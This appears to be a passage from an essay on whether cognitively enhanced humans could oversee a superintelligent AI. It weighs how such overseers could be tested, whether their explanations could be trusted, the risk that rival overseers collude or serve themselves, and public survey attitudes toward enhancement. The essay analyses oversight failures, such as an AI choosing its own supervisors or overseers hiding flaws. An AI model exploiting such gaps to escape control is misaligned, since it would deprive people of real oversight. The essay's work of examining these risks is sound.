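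**Credentials.** People trust a medical degree because established doctors award it. The first enhanced overseers would have no established predecessors to certify them, and later they could only certify one another. Ordinary examiners could test them on problems with known answers, but a perfect score would show that an overseer could do everything the examiners could, not that she could follow a superintelligence. The AI could set harder problems, but people would then be letting it choose its own supervisors.

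**Interests.** Goldman thinks an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Ordinary people wouldn't need to be clever to check who paid an overseer, who maintained her implant and whether she owned shares in the company that made the AI. A bias that all the overseers shared would be harder to detect. For example, they might all benefit if people believed the world needed more enhanced overseers, and there would be no neutral overseer to compare them with.

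Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2001 could have worked out that there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else knows how she does it. The regulator could have each overseer predict how many of 1,000 trial patients would suffer each side effect, keep the predictions sealed during the trial, and check them afterward.

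This is the most promising of the five, but it would take twenty years to settle the dispute about the liver. Levy points out that experts may also disagree about what counts as success, as they did over lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. As with an AI, an enhanced overseer's perfect record on questions people can check is little evidence of honesty on the rest.

An overseer's good forecasting record wouldn't by itself show that she was overseeing the AI, because she could match the AI's record by simply passing on its forecasts. To find out what she contributes, examiners could hide 30 flawed proposals among 300 and see how many she rejected. If she caught 27 and passed nearly all the sound ones, they would know that she could tell good proposals from bad. But they could only plant flaws that they or their AI assistants could devise, and the flaws that matter most might be much subtler.

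Levy concludes that people mostly use such criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If that is right, people's trust in enhanced overseers would have to build on trust they already had. People who believed a doctor they had known for thirty years might still believe her after a modest enhancement. They would have less reason to trust a stranger whom a company had raised for the job.

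### A faithful simplification or a persuasive story

Suppose the overseer explains that the drug blocks an enzyme which tumours need and healthy cells don't. She has left out thousands of other effects on the body so that the regulator can follow her. If none of those effects matters, the explanation is a faithful simplification, because the regulator would make the same decision if she could follow the whole account. But if one of them destroys the liver, the same explanation is persuasive and misleading, and the regulator can't tell from the explanation alone which kind she has been given.

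The overseer may not know which of the two she is giving. Danaher notes that people who know more than others may be unable to say what their judgement is based on. In the experiment with the swapped photographs, many people sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made. An enhanced overseer might recognise a good drug as a grandmaster recognises a good move, and then invent a tidy reason when asked.

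The regulator could test the explanation by using it to predict which of twenty variants of the molecule the AI would reject, then comparing her predictions with its verdicts. If the explanation had nothing to do with the AI's reasons, her predictions would be little better than guesses. But an explanation could be right about nearly everything and omit the one fact that mattered. If the missing effect appeared in one case in 10,000, a test of twenty cases would have only about a 0.2% chance of including it.

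Another enhanced overseer could spot the omission, if she was independent and wanted to. An AI might spot it too, and ordinary specialists could check parts of the account, such as whether healthy cells can do without the enzyme. Events would eventually expose some of the stories. But these checks would be little help to a regulator who has to decide alone this week.

Governments could require the overseers to explain more, but that might not help. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines two common ways of explaining algorithms. One is transparency about how the system works, and the other is the counterfactual, which tells people what would have changed the result. For instance, a bank may tell a customer that it would have granted her loan if she had earned £2,000 more. Pamuk argues that both are supposed to empower people but leave them dependent, and that explanations should instead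 help the public scrutinise those in power. For the regulator, this could mean learning who had chosen the AI's goals, which warnings the overseers had overruled and who stood to gain, all of which she could understand without knowing any chemistry.

### If the overseers served themselves

*Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) summarises Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End*, which argued against radical enhancement altogether. Agar held that people's values depend on what kind of being they are, so they have no reason to want changes that would turn them into something else. He expected radically enhanced beings to come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. He thought they would threaten ordinary people's autonomy even if they meant well, because ordinary people would be living under a power they couldn't understand.

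James Hughes was one of the four advocates of enhancement whom Agar's book criticised. In October 2026, after years of disagreement, he wrote that Agar had described a real danger, but that the fear of incomprehensible beings with alien interests fits superintelligent machines much better than enhanced humans. Hughes thinks people will be enhanced gradually, one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. A woman who receives a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy for ageing is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and pays taxes. Superintelligent machines, he argues, are arriving all at once and are opaque even to their makers.

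Hughes's reply is persuasive about the person in his example, but enhanced overseers would differ from her. There would be few of them, and they would control the most powerful machine in existence. They would probably need radical enhancement to understand a superintelligence, and AI forecasts leave little time to enhance them gradually. Hughes warns that wealth and power already set billionaires apart from everyone else. Enhanced overseers could have that sort of power as well as superior minds.

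Hughes recommends what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machine minds. Democratic governments would examine a machine's values and behaviour, and expand its legal status only as it earned trust. Governments could treat radically enhanced overseers in much the same way. A new overseer might begin by advising on reversible decisions and gain a vote on dangerous ones only after years of good work. This would be sensible, but it would take longer to get anyone ready to oversee a superintelligence.

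Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab by enhanced researchers. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that the usual problems of coordinating people and their incentives matter far more for a group whose task is to create superintelligence. Part of their defence is that they expect it to be easier to keep altruistic humans honest than to control a machine with inhuman drives. That may well be true, but the difficulty of controlling such a machine is also a reason not to build a superintelligence, in which case nobody would need to oversee one. Ordinary people would also have to design the group's institution to withstand members much better than them at finding loopholes.

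### Sharing, dividing and limiting power

The simplest remedy is to offer enhancement to everyone. Enhanced people would then be less of a separate class, and more citizens could check what the overseers told them. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) includes inequality and autonomy among the issues that enhancing implants raise. Free implants would deal with part of the inequality, but people who felt they had to accept one to keep their say in politics would lose some autonomy. A method that was safe for a dozen volunteers might also take decades to reach billions of people, and those volunteers would be in charge in the meantime.

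Governments could also appoint rival overseers. Suppose five of them review each proposal, and each has a one in ten chance of hiding a serious flaw. If they act independently, the chance that all five hide it is one in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that they have agreed to hide flaws together, the overall chance rises to about 2%, and adding a sixth overseer would barely change it. Keeping the overseers independent therefore matters more than adding more of them. Different countries could choose them, enhance them by different methods and reward them for exposing one another's mistakes. Even then, if the five understood each other better than they understood anyone else, they might become friends and cover for one another.

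Rotating enhanced overseers would give them less time to build up power. A term limit works for a president because she loses most of her power when she leaves office. An overseer with an edited genome would keep her abilities after leaving, and might know how to influence the AI from outside. Rotation would work better if her enhancement were a removable implant and people could make her give it up. Enhanced people would also be scarce. If a programme produced twelve overseers and three served at a time for five years each, it would run out of new ones after twenty years.

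The most useful safeguard may be for ordinary people to keep a veto over the AI's goals. They would decide what the AI was for and which risks were acceptable, and the overseers would judge whether a proposal met those terms. Since the overseers could also refuse proposals, neither group could make the AI do anything without the other's agreement.

Goals and means are not always easy to separate. Voters might approve a plan to end infectious disease without realising that it involved watching everyone's movements. They would therefore also need a veto over certain means, such as anything irreversible. But they would rely on the overseers to tell them which plans were irreversible, and a dishonest overseer could win approval for a harmful plan by misdescribing it. If the overseers controlled the machine and could ignore a refusal, the public's veto would be another of the pseudo-options that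 Sterz and colleagues warn about.

### Public attitudes to enhancement

Surveys give some idea of whether people would agree to any of this, though those below asked about enhancement in general, not about overseers. In 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that 28% of Americans would be likely to edit an embryo's genes to raise the child's chance of attending a leading college, if the editing were free and safe. For the same purpose, 38% would choose among embryos, and 68% would pay for or accept help preparing for the entrance test.

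In a survey published in 2022, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about brain implants that would let people process information faster and more accurately. 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it a bad idea, and the rest weren't sure. A majority expected the implants to widen the gap between rich and poor.

Pew also found strong opposition to gene editing for intelligence. In its survey of 20 countries and territories, published in 2020, a median of 14% considered it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, and a median of 82% called it a misuse of technology. India was an exception, with a majority in favour. In a 2018 survey of Americans, 19% considered editing for intelligence appropriate, while 72% approved of editing to treat a serious disease that the baby would otherwise be born with.

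These figures suggest that consent would be hard to obtain, but they don't settle whether enhanced overseers would be legitimate by Estlund's standard, which depends on whether an objection is reasonable and not on how many people share it. People's reluctance to be enhanced would also limit what wide access could achieve. In Pew's 2022 report, 78% of Americans said they would not want a brain implant for themselves, up from 66% in 2016, although the wording of the question had changed. If people kept to those answers, most would remain unenhanced even if implants were free.
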